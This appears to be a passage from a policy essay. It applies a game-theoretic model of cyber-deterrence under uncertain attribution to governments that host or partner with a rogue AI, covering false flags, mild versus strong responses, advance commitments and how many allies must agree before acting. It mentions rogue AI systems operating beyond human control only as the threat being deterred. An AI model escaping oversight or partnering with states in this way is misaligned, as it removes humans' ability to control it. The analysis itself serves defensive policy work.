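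The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets a chance to attack. Attacker *i* gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees a signal that may indicate an attack that never happened, miss a real one or point to the wrong attacker. The defender loses K if it is attacked. It gains *y*, between 0 and 1, from retaliating, but also loses 1 if the target is innocent.

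The defender therefore retaliates against a state when the probability of its guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it must be more than 75% sure. An attacker compares its gain with how much attacking would raise its risk of retaliation:

x > Σ (πᵢ − π₀) × r

For each signal, πᵢ is its probability if *i* attacks, π₀ is its probability if nobody does, and *r* is the chance that the defender then retaliates against *i*. Summing πᵢ*r* over all the signals gives *i*'s chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks, and summing π₀*r* gives its chance if nobody does. The threat of retaliation deters *i* only to the extent that the first sum is larger, so a state that expects retaliation whether or not it attacks has no reason to hold back.

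The defender's suspicions also depend on how often each state usually attacks. Suppose two states are equally likely to produce a certain signal when they attack, and the signal never appears otherwise. If both attack 20% of the time they get the chance, each is 50% likely to be guilty when the signal appears. If the first starts attacking 60% of the time, its probability of guilt rises to 75% and the second state's falls to 25%. The second state then attacks more often because it is less likely to be blamed. Aggression by one state therefore encourages all the others. Similarly, states hosting rogue AIs could escape suspicion if investigators blamed every attack on a state notorious for partnering with one.

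#### When better evidence makes deterrence worse

In Baliga and colleagues' model, better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but some improvements weaken it. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify.

In one example, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then discover code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find it, they are less sure that North Korea is responsible and retaliate only a third of the time. North Korea responds by attacking a third of the time instead of a quarter. Investigators could make the same mistake with a rogue AI if they found one partner's payments to an AI and then came to expect similar proof in every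 case.

In another example, Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks but mistakes many of them for Saudi ones. It stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia because it can no longer trust evidence of a Saudi attack. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes the evidence against Israel less reliable too, and Iran ends up not retaliating against anyone. The chance that Israel attacks when it has the opportunity rises from 80% to 100%, and the chance for Saudi Arabia rises from 50% to 100%.

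The model also helps explain false flags, because a state that wants to shift the blame does best to imitate one already under suspicion. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

#### Mild responses and advance commitments

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, which is a problem for anyone who wants a graded set of responses. A defender that is unsure who attacked may be tempted to use the milder weapon where it would otherwise have used the stronger one, and attackers know this. A government considering partnership with an AI might likewise expect nothing worse than a demand for inspection.

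But all the attackers in the model choose to attack. Many states hosting a rogue AI would not have chosen to host it, and fear of punishment cannot help a government detect something it has no means of detecting. Mild responses are valuable because they reach these states without harming them. However, other states might keep using mild responses even after they have strong evidence of partnership. They could reduce this risk by announcing in advance which evidence would lead to which response.

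Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, but it should not promise to retaliate more after every signal. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. They would also direct the extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive. For a rogue AI, the easiest states to deter might be those that depend on foreign trade and whose data centers outsiders can monitor well.

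Allies also have to agree on how many of them must be convinced before they respond. Suppose three allies judge the evidence independently, and each recognizes a real partner 70% of the time but wrongly accuses an innocent host 20% of the time. If all three must agree, they will respond to a real partner only 34% of the time and to an innocent host less than 1% of the time. If two are enough, the figures are 78% and about 10%. If a host would gain as much from an unpunished partnership as it would lose if the allies responded, it must expect a response at least half the time to be deterred, so only the two-ally rule would deter it. For sanctions they can later lift, the allies might accept the 10% risk of punishing an innocent host, but for an air strike they should require all three to agree.
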